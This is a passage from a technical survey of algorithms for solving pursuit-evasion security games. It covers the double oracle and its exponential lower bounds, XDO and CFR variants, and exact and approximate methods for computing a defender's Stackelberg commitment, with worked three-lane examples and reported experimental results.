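For two decades, the evidence that the double oracle algorithm performs well came mainly from experiments. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) then constructed games on which the plain version, which adds whole pure strategies, takes exponentially many rounds (*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*).

In one game, both players name a number between 0 and $2^k - 1$. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The best response to an opponent whose highest number is $m$ is therefore at most $m + 1$, and the method moves up one number at a time towards the equilibrium, in which both players name the largest number. The players enter their numbers one binary digit at a time, so a machine with a number of states proportional to $k$ can referee the game. With 20 digits and a random start, the expected number of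 rounds is in the hundreds of thousands. The equilibrium uses only one strategy per player, so an equilibrium with small support can still take many rounds to find.

This result measures a game's size by the length of its rules. When Zhang and Sandholm measure size by the game tree instead, their zero-sum example takes exponentially many rounds only if the algorithm always breaks ties in the worst way, both between equilibria of the restricted game and between best responses. They also note that the sequence-form double oracle needs only polynomially many rounds in the size of the tree, because there can be far fewer sequences to add than pure strategies.

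This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In the number game the players see nothing, so every pure strategy is a single full-length sequence, and the sequence-form version would go through the same steps. Its number of rounds is polynomial in the size of the tree only because the tree is exponential in $k$. The track-leaving game also has short rules and a very large tree. On G1, the guarantee would have allowed roughly 275,000 rounds, one for each sequence of either player, and the method needed 209. Its good performance on these graphs is therefore an experimental finding, and it could in principle perform much worse on a different graph.

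### Mixing at every information set

*XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) offers another way to avoid the exponential number of pure strategies. It illustrates the problem with a game in which one player picks one of two tables, both players see the choice, and they then play rock-paper-scissors at that table. The second player has nine pure strategies, because each one specifies a move for both tables. In 122 of 150 trials with random starting strategies, the plain double oracle added all nine.

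Extensive-form double oracle (XDO) also adds a complete strategy in each round, but lets players combine its actions with those from other stored strategies. If one stored strategy plays rock at both tables and another plays paper at both, the restricted game also allows rock at the first table and paper at the second. With exact best responses, the number of rounds is at most the number of information sets, including the final ones after a player's last move. Each best response specifies an action at every information set, so XDO needs no temporary leaves. On the small game that Bošanský and colleagues used to demonstrate their method, XDO finishes in three rounds instead of four, but its restricted games are larger.

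On Leduc poker, a game with six cards, XDO was less exploitable after 7 rounds than the plain method after 150, and it needed fewer rounds than the sequence-form version. On two other games, judged by the number of game states visited, it beat the sequence-form version and, by a smaller margin, an improved form of CFR. One of those games was Leduc poker with every action duplicated, which favours methods that leave out redundant actions. McAleer and colleagues did not test games with tracks, and they replaced the linear programs inside the sequence-form method with CFR, so these results don't show which approach would solve the patrol games faster.

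The number of rounds also doesn't show how much computation each round takes. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023) analyses a version of XDO that repeatedly halves the permitted error in the restricted game. In the worst case, its total computation grows exponentially with the number of information sets. The paper's own method checks for new best responses at regular intervals, such as every 50 passes, instead of waiting for an accurate solution. The 2014 method avoids this particular problem because it uses an exact linear program, which has no error tolerance to halve.

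### Newer versions

Work in 2026 has mostly tried to make better use of the information a solver already has. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) starts from a method that keeps adjusting the weights of the strategies in the restricted game without ever solving that game exactly. When this method finds a new strategy, it normally resets all the weights to be equal. Virtual double oracle instead gives the new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been included from the start, which takes one calculation against the opponent's average strategy. If two old strategies have weights 2 and 1 and the new one gets 3, their shares are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 instead of 1/3 each. In small card games this often reduced exploitability, but the best results came from discounting the history by an amount chosen afterwards. With imperfect best responses, the undiscounted version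 did worse than the equal reset on two of the three main games.

*CAP-DO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a defender who faces the same sites every week with different target values. It uses a model trained on solved games to suggest starting actions for the next restricted game. The method still checks the answer with the usual best-response test over all actions before accepting it, so a poor suggestion slows the solver but cannot produce a false equilibrium. It needed fewer best-response searches than the alternatives tested in inspection games with up to 9,880 actions per player. Each player moves only once in those games, and neither has to react to a discovery.

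CFR has improved more than the double oracle since 2014. The variant CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero after each update, so an action that did badly early on can return as soon as it becomes useful. Solvers also commonly update the players in turn, so that the second responds to the first player's newest strategy. *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports that this routinely speeds up the solver by one to two orders of magnitude. The usual explanation is that alternation works like a forecast of the opponent's next move. Li and Huang tested this by giving a rival version the same information as a temporary forecast. Its error was 5 to 154 times larger on a family of two-by-two games, so the explanation fails, at least in its simplest form.

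*GPU-CFR* (2026) reports an 80-fold speed-up from compiling a game to run on graphics processors. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve, a program that evolves code with language models, to search for new rules for accumulating regrets, turning them into a strategy and averaging the results. The plain CFR in the 2014 comparison therefore understates what an approximate solver could do on the track-leaving game today. Faster passes would shorten the time CFR spends on its slow final convergence, but it would still return an approximation, whereas the double oracle returns an exact equilibrium.

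## Computing the defender's best commitment

The exact methods for the zero-sum game assume that the defender's gain is the evader's loss. Under that assumption, a defender who commits first does no better than in equilibrium. If the evader prefers some destinations to others while the defender only wants a capture, the defender can do better by committing first than in equilibrium. However, the best commitment is also much harder to compute in a game with tracks.

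### Three lanes with unequal rewards

Suppose the three lanes lead to destinations worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to an evader who gets through, and an evader who is caught gets −1. The defender gets 1 for a capture in any lane and −1 for an escape. As before, the defender looks for tracks in one lane and then blocks one exit, so any pure plan catches the evader in at most two lanes.

Let $c_i$ be the probability of capture in lane $i$. These three probabilities add up to at most 2, and the defender can achieve any combination that respects this limit. With $r_i$ for the reward in lane $i$, the evader expects

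$$r_i - (1 + r_i)\,c_i$$

from taking it. If the defender protects one lane too heavily, the evader goes elsewhere. Suppose the defender uses its full total of 2 and makes all three lanes equally attractive, each worth $u$ to the evader. Then $c_i = (r_i - u)/(1 + r_i)$, and the three probabilities add up to 2 when $u = -7/37$.

| Lane | Evader's reward | Probability of capture | Defender's payoff if the evader takes it |
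|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 22/37 | 7/37 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 25/37 | 13/37 |
| 3 | 2 | 27/37 | 17/37 |

To carry this out, the defender leaves lane 1 open with probability 15/37, lane 2 with probability 12/37 and lane 3 with probability 10/37. It then looks at one of the remaining two lanes, blocks that lane if it finds tracks, and otherwise blocks the other.

The evader is indifferent, so in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium it breaks the tie in the defender's favor and takes lane 3. The defender gets 17/37, or about 0.46. No commitment does better, because to raise the capture probability in lane 3 and still have the evader choose it, the defender would have to make the other two lanes more dangerous too, and the total would exceed 2.

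Now suppose the evader cannot observe the defender's strategy. If it always took lane 3, the defender would always cover that lane. In the Nash equilibrium, the evader takes each lane with probability 1/3, which makes the defender indifferent about which lane to leave open. The defender plays the same strategy as before but catches the evader only two times in three, for a payoff of 1/3.

The whole benefit of commitment, about 0.13, therefore depends on how the evader chooses among lanes that give it the same payoff. If it broke the tie by taking lane 1, the defender would get 7/37, which is less than its Nash payoff. The defender can prevent this by moving 0.01 of capture probability from lane 3 to the other lanes. The evader then strictly prefers lane 3, and the defender's payoff falls by only 0.02.

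### When the two strategies coincide

A result by Korzhyk and colleagues explains why the defender's strategy is the same in both cases. They study security games, in which an attacker chooses one target and the defender assigns guards to schedules, each covering a set of targets. Covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. They prove that every strong Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy if a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it.

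The three-lane game meets this condition. The lanes are the targets, and each plan covers up to two of them. For example, the defender can cover only lane 1 by looking there and blocking that lane regardless of what it finds.

A commitment is not optimal if it leaves the attacker a higher payoff than the minimum the defender could hold it to. The proof constructs a better commitment from a strategy that does hold the attacker to that minimum, by reducing coverage of the targets the attacker liked best under the original commitment until the attacker only just prefers them again. Those targets still have more coverage than they had originally, so the defender is better off. The subset condition allows the defender to reduce coverage on some targets without affecting the others.

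Air marshals violate the condition because they have to fly complete tours. In one example by Korzhyk and colleagues, a single marshal covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker never wants to attack targets 3 and 4, and the defender much prefers an attack on target 1 to one on target 2. If the marshal covers targets 1 and 2 with probability $p$, the attacker gets $5 - 3p$ from target 1 and $4 - p$ from target 2, so it switches to target 2 once $p$ exceeds 1/2. The defender's best commitment is to cover targets 3 and 4 half the time, even though the attacker won't attack them, and this gives the defender a payoff of 9.5. In the Nash equilibrium, the marshal always covers targets 1 and 2, the attacker picks target 2, and the defender gets −2.

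The same difficulty can arise in the full search game. A unit waiting at a junction catches the evader on every route that passes through at that moment, and it can't cover only some of those routes. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium strategy is a good commitment in this game. In the experiments of Korzhyk and colleagues, equilibrium and commitment strategies rarely differed even without the subset condition, but they often differed when the attacker could hit several targets at once.

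### Why trees make the problem hard

In a one-shot general-sum game, the best commitment is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium. A solver can find the best commitment with one linear program for each of the follower's pure strategies, while no polynomial-time method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium. In a game tree, the number of follower strategies can grow exponentially with the size of the tree, and so can the number of linear programs. Joshua Letchford and Vincent Conitzer proved in 2010 that computing the best commitment is NP-hard once the tree contains chance moves or hidden information.

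The leader influences the follower's choices through what it promises to do later. In a game tree, a single later move may reward one choice and make another too attractive, so the solver can't settle the choices one by one. Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games*, showed that simultaneous moves alone make the problem NP-hard, even if the players see everything else and there are no chance events. They also studied a leader who can send signals to the follower during play, which often makes the problem easy again.

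| Game | Commitment without signals | Commitment with signals |
|---|---|---|
| One move each | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Turns, everything visible, no chance | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Turns, everything visible, with chance | NP-hard, but easy to approximate | Polynomial |
| Simultaneous moves, past moves visible | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Hidden information, no chance | NP-hard | Polynomial |

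"Easy to approximate" means the running time is polynomial in the size of the tree and in one divided by the permitted error. The polynomial-time result for games with signals, in the last row, came a year later with the relaxation described below.

*Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* (Aradhye, Bošanský and Hlaváček, 2021) extends the easy cases from trees to directed graphs, including those with cycles. Its polynomial-time method lets the players' strategies depend on a limited memory of earlier moves. The method cannot extend to hidden information in general unless P = NP, so it does not help with tracks.

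The track-leaving game has no chance moves, but it has simultaneous moves and hidden information. However, NP-hardness is a worst-case result, and a game in which the evader has only a few hundred routes is far from the worst case.

### One program per plan

The method for one-shot games works on the three-lane game, where the evader has only three plans. For each lane, the program finds the strategy that maximizes the defender's payoff when the evader takes that lane, subject to the evader's payoff there being at least as high as in the other lanes. The three maximum payoffs are 7/37, 13/37 and 17/37, so the defender commits to the strategy that yields 17/37.

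A solver could convert a larger tree into a one-shot game and do the same, but it would need a constraint for every alternative plan in each program. In 2015 Bošanský and Čermák replaced these with constraints on sequences. Let $r$ be the defender's realization plan, $v_I$ the evader's value at information set $I$, and $g_e$ the evader's payoff for a pair of sequences. For each evader sequence $\sigma$, the program requires

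$$v_{I(\sigma)} = s_\sigma + \sum_{I' \text{ after } \sigma} v_{I'} + \sum_{\sigma_d} g_e(\sigma_d, \sigma)\, r(\sigma_d), \qquad s_\sigma \ge 0.$$

The slack $s_\sigma$ measures how much the evader would lose by taking the last action of $\sigma$ instead of its best one. To make a particular plan a best response, the program sets the slack to zero for every sequence in that plan. For a plan that takes lane 3, $s_3 = 0$, while $s_1$ and $s_2$ can be any nonnegative numbers.

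Each program is now linear in the size of the tree, but there is still one for every plan. Bošanský and Čermák therefore also wrote a single mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable $x_\sigma$ is 1 if the evader plays $\sigma$ and 0 if it doesn't, and a large constant $M$ connects it to the slack:

$$0 \le s_\sigma \le M(1 - x_\sigma).$$

When $x_\sigma = 1$, the slack must be zero. When $x_\sigma = 0$, the constraint allows any possible slack, as long as $M$ is large enough. In the three-lane game, $M = 3$ is enough because the evader's payoffs lie between −1 and 2.

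The defender's payoff now depends on both players' variables, and multiplying them would make the program nonlinear. The program avoids this with a variable $p(z)$ for each leaf $z$, which is at most $r$ for the defender's sequence leading to $z$ and at most $x$ for the evader's. In a game without chance, the $p(z)$ must also add up to 1. Together, these constraints force each $p(z)$ to equal the probability of reaching $z$, so the objective is the sum over leaves of $p(z)$ times the defender's payoff at $z$.

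The program needs only one yes-or-no variable per evader sequence. It also shows that the problem is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to the class NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in that class. Bošanský and Čermák tested it on the general-sum search game with three destinations, against two methods that first convert the tree into a one-shot game:

| Time in seconds | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
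|---|---|---|---|
| One program per plan, converted tree | 89 | 7,764 | – |
| Mixed-integer program, converted tree | 122 | 3,067 | – |
| One program per plan, sequences | 41 | 2,485 | – |
| Mixed-integer program, sequences | 19 | 676 | 22,847 |

The six-step game took more than six hours to solve, although it had only about 860,000 nodes and 470 evader plans. The same program took 0.2 seconds on randomly generated games in which the follower had 4,000 plans, so the number of evader plans can't explain the long running time. Much of the difficulty must come from the defender's side, where two units produce a very large number of sequences. The double oracle took much less time to solve zero-sum search games with trees about 100,000 times larger.

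The program's first upper limit on the payoff is also too loose to rule out much, even with three lanes. A mixed-integer solver normally starts by letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which gives an upper limit on the true answer. It then fixes these variables one at a time and discards any branch whose limit is too low. In the three-lane game, it can start by setting $x$ to 1/3 for each lane. The constraint on the slack then hardly restricts anything, and the variables $p(z)$ can put all their weight on captures. The first limit is therefore 1, as if capture were certain, although the true answer is 0.46.

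### Signals as a relaxation

The following year, Čermák, Bošanský and colleagues found a tighter limit in *Using Correlated Strategies for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* by first solving a different problem, in which the leader can send signals that recommend actions to the follower and choose its own moves to match. Before play starts, the leader draws a complete plan for the follower from a probability distribution that both players know. The follower learns each recommendation only when it reaches the information set where the recommendation applies, and it must have no reason to disobey. The best commitment of this kind is a Stackelberg extensive-form correlated equilibrium.

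A small example that Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues use shows how signals can help. The follower can leave at once, which gives it 2 and is bad for the leader. If it stays, it goes left or right, and the leader then chooses between two outcomes. The leader's payoff comes first:

| Follower's move | Leader's first option | Leader's second option |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 4, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Right | 0, 1 | 1, 3 |

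Without signals, the leader can get 1 by promising to play its second option on the right and its first on the left. The follower then stays, goes right and receives 3. The leader would prefer to mix its options evenly on the left, which would give it 2 on average and the follower 1, but the follower leaves if it expects only 1.

With signals, the leader tosses a coin after the follower has decided to stay. On heads, the leader recommends left. It mixes its two options evenly if the follower goes left and threatens to play the first option if the follower goes right. The follower gets 1 in either direction, so it obeys. On tails, the leader recommends right, and the follower gets 3. Before the toss, the follower's expected payoff is therefore 2, which is just enough to make it stay. The leader's expected payoff is 1.5.

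The follower has to decide whether to stay before it knows the result of the toss. If it moved only once, after receiving its signal, each signal would come with an ordinary commitment, and the leader's average payoff across those commitments can't exceed its payoff from the best one. Signals therefore don't help the leader in a two-player one-shot game, as *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022) also notes. In the three-lane game, where the evader moves once, the value stays at 17/37 when signals are allowed.

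An ordinary commitment is a commitment with signals in which the leader always recommends the same plan. The best payoff with signals is therefore an upper bound on the best payoff without them. If the solution recommends only one action at each of the follower's information sets, the bound is exact and the solver has found a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In the three-lane game, the bound equals the best payoff without signals, whereas the fractional version of the 2015 program gives 1. In other games, the bound can be far above the best payoff without signals, so it is not a safe estimate of that payoff.

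When the solution recommends two actions at the same information set, the method of Čermák and colleagues splits the problem into branches, each forcing one of the actions. In the example above, the first limit is 1.5, and the solution recommends both left and right. Forcing right gives 1. Forcing left gives 0, because the follower then leaves unless the leader offers it the full 2. The best answer without signals is therefore 1. In larger games, the solver continues with the branch that has the highest limit, and stops when no remaining limit exceeds the value of the best complete solution found so far.

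Čermák and colleagues tested three versions, which differ in how they impose a single recommendation. One creates a separate branch for each action, as in the example. The other two add yes-or-no variables, either for one information set at a time or for every set with conflicting recommendations. They reran the 2015 program for comparison:

| Time in seconds | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
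| Mixed-integer program from 2015 | 25 | 863 | 42,261 |
| Signals, separate branches | 9 | 212 | 10,790 |
| Signals, variables for one set at a time | 5 | 272 | 11,263 |
| Signals, variables for all conflicting sets | 6 | 257 | 11,997 |

The new method was almost four times as fast as the old program on the six-step game. The old program took nearly twice as long in this comparison as in its original 2015 test, so times from the two papers are not directly comparable. Against the 2015 time, the new method would appear only about twice as fast.

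The difference was far greater on random games. In games with about a million follower plans, the 2015 program typically needed ten minutes, while the new methods often finished in under a second. Of 844 games of roughly this size, the version with separate branches solved 583 within a second but took almost 13 minutes on its slowest. The version that adds variables for all conflicting sets never took more than 57 seconds, so it is the safer choice for an unfamiliar game.

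The gain on the search game was modest because the evader has few plans. The 2015 program has one yes-or-no variable per evader sequence, so it has few to fix, and its size grows only in proportion to the tree. The program with signals needs a joint probability for each relevant pair of sequences, one from each player, so it can grow with the square of the tree's size. A good upper limit avoids much more branching when the follower has a million plans than when it has 470. Each program also takes more computation to solve in the search game because the defender has so many sequences.

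Marchesi and colleagues point out that the 2016 definition of a relevant pair leaves some of the program's constraints undefined, and they use an earlier definition instead. The program also needs extra constraints for games with both hidden information and chance. For those games, the modified program still gives a valid upper limit, but its solution may not be a correlated equilibrium.

### Why it is hard to start small

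The double oracle succeeded on the zero-sum game because it built only a small part of the game. Its method of adding best responses doesn't carry over to commitment, because the leader may need moves that are not best responses to anything the follower currently does. These moves serve as threats or make another choice more tempting to the follower, and a solver that adds only best responses may never include them.

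Solvers for one-shot security games use a different method, called column generation. They compute the best commitment in a restricted game, then estimate how much each missing strategy could improve it. This estimate, called a reduced cost, combines the strategy's payoff with the dual values that the linear program assigns to its constraints. Černý, Bošanský and Kiekintveld tried this method on game trees in *Incremental Strategy Generation for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2018) and found that it often rebuilt nearly the whole game.

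One example shows why the method can add sequences it doesn't need. The leader can get 1 in the left half of a tree and at most 0.5 in the right half. The restricted game already contains an optimal commitment on the left, so nothing needs adding. But the leaves on the right have positive payoffs, and the restricted program has no constraints there whose dual values could offset them, so the method treats these leaves as promising. After two rounds it has added every sequence in the game.

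Černý and colleagues replace each missing subtree with a gadget, a single leader move that leads directly to one of the subtree's outcomes. For any payoff to the follower, only the outcomes or mixtures that are best for the leader matter, so the gadget can leave out the rest. In the signalling example, a gadget replacing everything after "stay" would keep only the outcomes (4, 0) and (1, 3). By choosing the first with probability 1/3, the leader could give the follower exactly 2 and keep 2 for itself. That is more than the 1.5 it can get with signals or the 1 it can get without them, because the gadget omits the follower's choice between left and right.

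This optimism makes the method exact. As long as the restricted game contains each of the follower's information sets either completely or not at all, its value is at least that of the full game. If the current solution reaches a gadget, the solver replaces that gadget with the next part of the real tree. Once the solution reaches no gadgets, the leader could carry it out in the full game, so its value is also at most that of the full game, and the two values are equal. Černý and colleagues prove this for commitments with signals, then use the same branching as in 2016 to remove the signals.

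They found the exact version of limited practical use, and their reported results are for a faster variant without guarantees. The variant doesn't keep the follower's information sets complete, simplifies the gadgets, and subtracts a penalty from the leader's payoff in them. Breaking up information sets can greatly reduce what the leader earns. In one example, the follower can't see whether the leader goes left or right. By mixing the two equally, the leader gets the follower to make a choice that earns the leader 5 on average. The variant expands only the more attractive left side and misses the benefit of going right, so the leader gets 1.

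The tests used FlipIt with five rounds and about 11 million nodes, not the track-leaving game. Even with small penalties, the final program was usually less than an eighth of its full size. With the largest penalty, it shrank to 2.8% of full size on one graph, where the typical loss to the leader was 6.4%. Running times often fell, but less reliably. On the most complex graph, when players received no information during play, the method expanded only a few gadgets per iteration, so it had to solve many programs.

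FlipIt is a demanding test because almost every follower strategy is a best response to some leader strategy. Černý and colleagues expect better results in games where the follower has many strategies it would never use. It is not known whether the search game is one of them. Its evader already has few plans, and solving it requires a method that saves work on the defender's side.

### Improving a commitment during play

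Another way to save work is to compute a rough strategy for the whole game in advance and improve it only in the part that play reaches. Poker programs do this safely in zero-sum games. Ling and Brown (2021), in *Safe Search for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, show why a leader needs more safeguards.

In their example, chance picks one of two branches, and the follower then either leaves or enters a subgame. The leader's payoff comes first:

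| Branch | If the follower leaves | Subgame under the rough strategy | Subgame after improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, −1 |
| Second | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

Under the rough strategy, the follower enters on the first branch and leaves on the second, so the leader averages 1.5. The leader can gain 1 in each subgame by improving its strategy there. But if the follower knows the leader will make these improvements, it leaves on the first branch and enters on the second, and the leader's average drops to 0.5.

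The remedy is to limit how much the follower's payoff can change. In this example, the follower must still get at least 0 in the first subgame and at most 2 in the second. Ling and Brown derive such limits for the whole tree and add them to the 2015 mixed-integer program for each subgame. The follower's best response to the rough strategy then remains a best response, and the leader does at least as well as before.

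In a five-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, this search raised the leader's payoff from 5.03 to 5.29 with at most 100 seconds per subgame. Solving the full game with the 2015 program took five hours to produce any improvement but then reached 5.65. On a general-sum version of Leduc poker with eight cards, the solver could not set up the full program within three hours, while the search slightly improved the leader's result.

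In both games, players can see past bids or bets, which divide the tree into manageable subgames. The track-leaving game can't be divided this way because almost nothing becomes known to both players before it ends.

### Evaders who make mistakes

A strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the evader always plays a best response, so some of the defender's information sets may be impossible to reach. For example, a unit might find tracks in a corner that no sensible evader would visit. If the defender's reaction there doesn't affect the evader's other choices, it doesn't change the expected payoff, and a solver may return a strategy in which the unit ignores the tracks.

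Quasi-perfect equilibrium avoids this by requiring sensible play even after a mistake. Marchesi and colleagues extend it to commitments. The defender's strategy must be optimal at every information set, and the evader must respond well at each of its own. Each player allows for mistakes by the other, but not for its own future mistakes.

To compute such an equilibrium, they force both players to give every sequence a small minimum probability, and study what happens as these minimums shrink to zero. The minimum must shrink faster for longer sequences. For example, it can be $\varepsilon$ for one action, $\varepsilon^2$ for two, and so on. If a first action had a minimum of $\varepsilon$ and each of its two continuations had $\varepsilon/3$, a player who gave the first action only its minimum would have to follow it with the worse continuation a third of the time. This would hold however small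 $\varepsilon$ became, so the mistake would never disappear from the strategy.

Marchesi and colleagues prove that the limits of Stackelberg equilibria in these altered games are quasi-perfect. Their algorithm adds the minimum probabilities to the program with signals, and it branches in the same way as Čermák and colleagues' algorithm. Because the probabilities are tiny, it needs exact fractions instead of ordinary computer arithmetic, and the team had to fix an error in the exact part of an existing solver. In practice the algorithm uses one small value of $\varepsilon$, so it finds an approximate solution. They tested it on a reduced search game and on Goofspiel, with trees of thousands of nodes, far smaller than those in the 2015 tests.

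Quasi-perfection covers mistakes that are vanishingly rare. Real evaders may make them often, and more readily when the cost is small. A common model for this is quantal response, in which the evader chooses plan $j$ with probability

$$q_j = \frac{e^{\lambda u_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda u_k}},$$

where $u_j$ is the evader's expected payoff from the plan. At $\lambda = 0$ it chooses completely at random, and as $\lambda$ grows it comes closer to a best response. A quantal Stackelberg equilibrium is the defender's best commitment against such an evader.

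In the three-lane game, the strong Stackelberg strategy makes all lanes equally attractive, so a quantal evader takes each with probability 1/3, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The defender gets 1/3 instead of 17/37 and loses the whole benefit of commitment. If the defender instead sets the capture probabilities to 0.62, 0.68 and 0.70, lane 3 becomes clearly more attractive. With $\lambda = 10$, the evader then takes lane 3 about 62% of the time and the defender gets about 0.37. However, against an evader who never makes mistakes, the defender gets 0.40 instead of 0.46.

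The exponentials make the defender's payoff a nonlinear function of its strategy, so the linear and mixed-integer programs above no longer solve the problem directly. The defender also has to estimate $\lambda$. If its estimate is too high, it will rely on small payoff differences that the evader may ignore.

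## Approximate commitments by sampling and evolution

Exact methods for computing the best commitment take hours on a search game with six steps and soon run out of time or memory on larger ones. The Warsaw group has tested two kinds of method that avoid linear and mixed-integer programs. One samples the evader's plans with tree search, and the other evolves a population of defender strategies. Both return good strategies for much larger games, but neither bounds how far those strategies are from the best one.

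### Choosing the evader's plan first

One exact approach fixes an evader plan, computes the best commitment that makes this plan a best response, and repeats this for every plan. Karwowski and Mańdziuk (2020), in *Double-Oracle Sampling Method for Stackelberg Equilibrium Approximation in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, keep the idea but sample the plans and replace each linear program with small adjustments to the defender's behaviour strategy. The loop is as follows:

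1. Sample an evader plan. The tree search builds it move by move, favouring moves that led to high defender payoffs in earlier rounds while still trying neglected ones.
2. Start the defender with a single line of play that does well against this plan.
3. Check whether the evader has a better plan against the defender's current strategy.
4. If so, change the defender's probabilities to make the better plan less attractive compared with the sampled one, and return to step 3.
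5. If not, record the strategy, change the probabilities to raise the defender's payoff, and return to step 3.
6. When the payoff stops rising, report the best recorded payoff to the tree search and sample another plan.

The program abandons a plan if 10,000 consecutive corrections fail to make it a best response. At the end, it returns the best strategy recorded for any plan.

To make the corrections in step 4, the program scores each defender action $a$. Let $r$ be the sampled plan, $b$ the better one, and $u_e$ the evader's expected payoff. At an information set that the defender can reach against both plans, the score is

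$$s(a) = \big[u_e(a,r) - u_e(a,b)\big] - \big[u_e(r) - u_e(b)\big].$$

In the first bracket the defender takes $a$, and in the second it keeps its current probabilities. An action therefore scores well if it favours the sampled plan more than the current mixture does. In step 5, the score is how much the action would add to the defender's payoff. The program keeps a running total of each action's scores, divides it by the sum of the absolute values of all scores so far, and adds the result to the action's probability. It then sets negative probabilities to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

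In the three-lane game with rewards of 1, 1.5 and 2, we can treat the defender's decision as a single choice of which lane to leave open. Suppose the sampled plan is lane 3 and the defender starts by always leaving lane 2 open.

| | Lane 1 open | Lane 2 open | Lane 3 open | Evader's best lane | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| After one correction | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 2 | 0 |
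| After two corrections | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 3 | −0.17 |
| After one improvement step | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 3 | −0.29 |
| Best commitment | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 3 (tie) | 0.46 |

Two corrections make lane 3 the evader's best response, but they leave it open far too often. The first improvement step makes this worse because the running totals still contain the earlier corrections. The probability of leaving lane 3 open starts to fall in the second step. The method needs many such steps, and Karwowski and Mańdziuk allow up to 5,000 per sampled plan.

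Step 3 is slow because the program may have to check every evader plan. The program therefore stores 50 plans that were best responses earlier and tries them first. Without this shortcut, games longer than four steps were impractical.

To save memory, the program stores only the part of the defender's strategy tree that it has used, and it occasionally adds an untried action. The nodes of this tree are the defender's actual information sets, so the restricted Warsaw encoding does not limit this method.

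Karwowski and Mańdziuk tested the method on 30 search games with four to six steps, all on one graph, and on two sets of 25 warehouse layouts. It was the slowest method on search games with up to a million nodes. At around ten million nodes, it finished every run within the 200-hour limit, while the two exact methods solved none of the games. The gadget method of Černý and colleagues reached the time limit in at least 40% of cases.

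The sampling method slightly exceeded the time limit on the largest warehouse games, which had about a billion nodes. It needed only 8 GB of memory, whereas the methods based on linear and mixed-integer programs began to run out of memory at ten million nodes, even with 256 GB.

### Breeding mixed strategies

The evolutionary solver works on many defender strategies at once. Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Evolution of Strategies in Sequential Security Games*, represent each one as a list of complete plans with a probability for each. In the first generation, every strategy consists of one random plan. Each later generation involves four operations:

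- **Crossover** merges two strategies and halves all their probabilities. It then deletes each plan with probability $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the plan's new probability, but always keeps the most likely plan. Finally, it rescales the remaining probabilities.
- **Mutation** picks one plan and one time step, and replaces all the plan's moves from that step on with random legal moves.
- **Scoring** checks every evader plan to find the best response, breaking ties in the defender's favour, and records what the defender earns against it.
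- **Selection** keeps the two best strategies, then repeatedly draws two at random and usually keeps the better one.

The solver stops after 20 generations without improvement. Most runs took fewer than 30 generations, so they had found their final answer within the first ten.

The deletions keep the lists short but can remove plans that the defender needs. In the three-lane game, suppose one parent always leaves lane 1 open and the other leaves lanes 2 and 3 open with equal probability. Their offspring has probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Crossover deletes each of the two less likely plans with probability 9/16. The best commitment uses all three plans, but all three survive only 19% of the time.

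Żychowski and Mańdziuk ran the evolutionary solver 30 times on each of 90 search games, 150 warehouse games and 60 FlipIt games. Exact methods had found the optimum for 60, 100 and 45 of these, respectively. For the games with a known optimum, the table below gives the share solved optimally, then the mean and worst gaps to the optimum. The evolutionary solver's scores for search games come from the restricted encoding, and the FlipIt gaps are on a payoff scale from −1 to 1.

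| Method | Search games | Warehouse games | FlipIt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-oracle sampling | 37%, 0.015, 0.058 | 74%, 0.001, 0.006 | 58%, 0.004, 0.012 |
| Evolution | 47%, 0.025, 0.096 | 72%, 0.001, 0.013 | 73%, 0.009, 0.032 |
| Gadgets (Černý and colleagues) | 43%, 0.084, 0.276 | 77%, 0.072, 0.325 | 63%, 0.014, 0.127 |

The defender gets at least 1 for a capture and −1 for a crossing, so a gap of 0.025 in a search game means at most one extra crossing in 80 plays. The sampling method solved fewer search games exactly than the evolutionary solver, but its average and worst results were better. One likely reason is that the sampling method changes probabilities in small steps, so it ends close to the optimum without reaching it. It can also use reactions that the restricted encoding leaves out.

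The evolutionary solver's success rates are based on the best of 30 runs. It found the optimum at least once in 133 games across the three families, but in 23 of those games only one run found it. A single run per game should therefore find the optimum less often than the table shows.

Mutation seems to be its weak point in search games. Only 2% of mutations improved a strategy there, compared with 32% in warehouse games. A search-game plan contains many reaction routes, and changing one has no effect unless a unit finds the corresponding tracks. When Żychowski and Mańdziuk mutated only the routes that affect the result against the evader's current best response, the share of optimal solutions rose from 47% to 64%. The restricted encoding therefore contains an optimal strategy in at least 64% of these games, so some of the earlier failures came from the evolutionary search rather than the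 encoding.

The evolutionary solver was the fastest of the five methods compared, two of which were exact. Its running time grew exponentially with game length, but more slowly than that of the exact methods.

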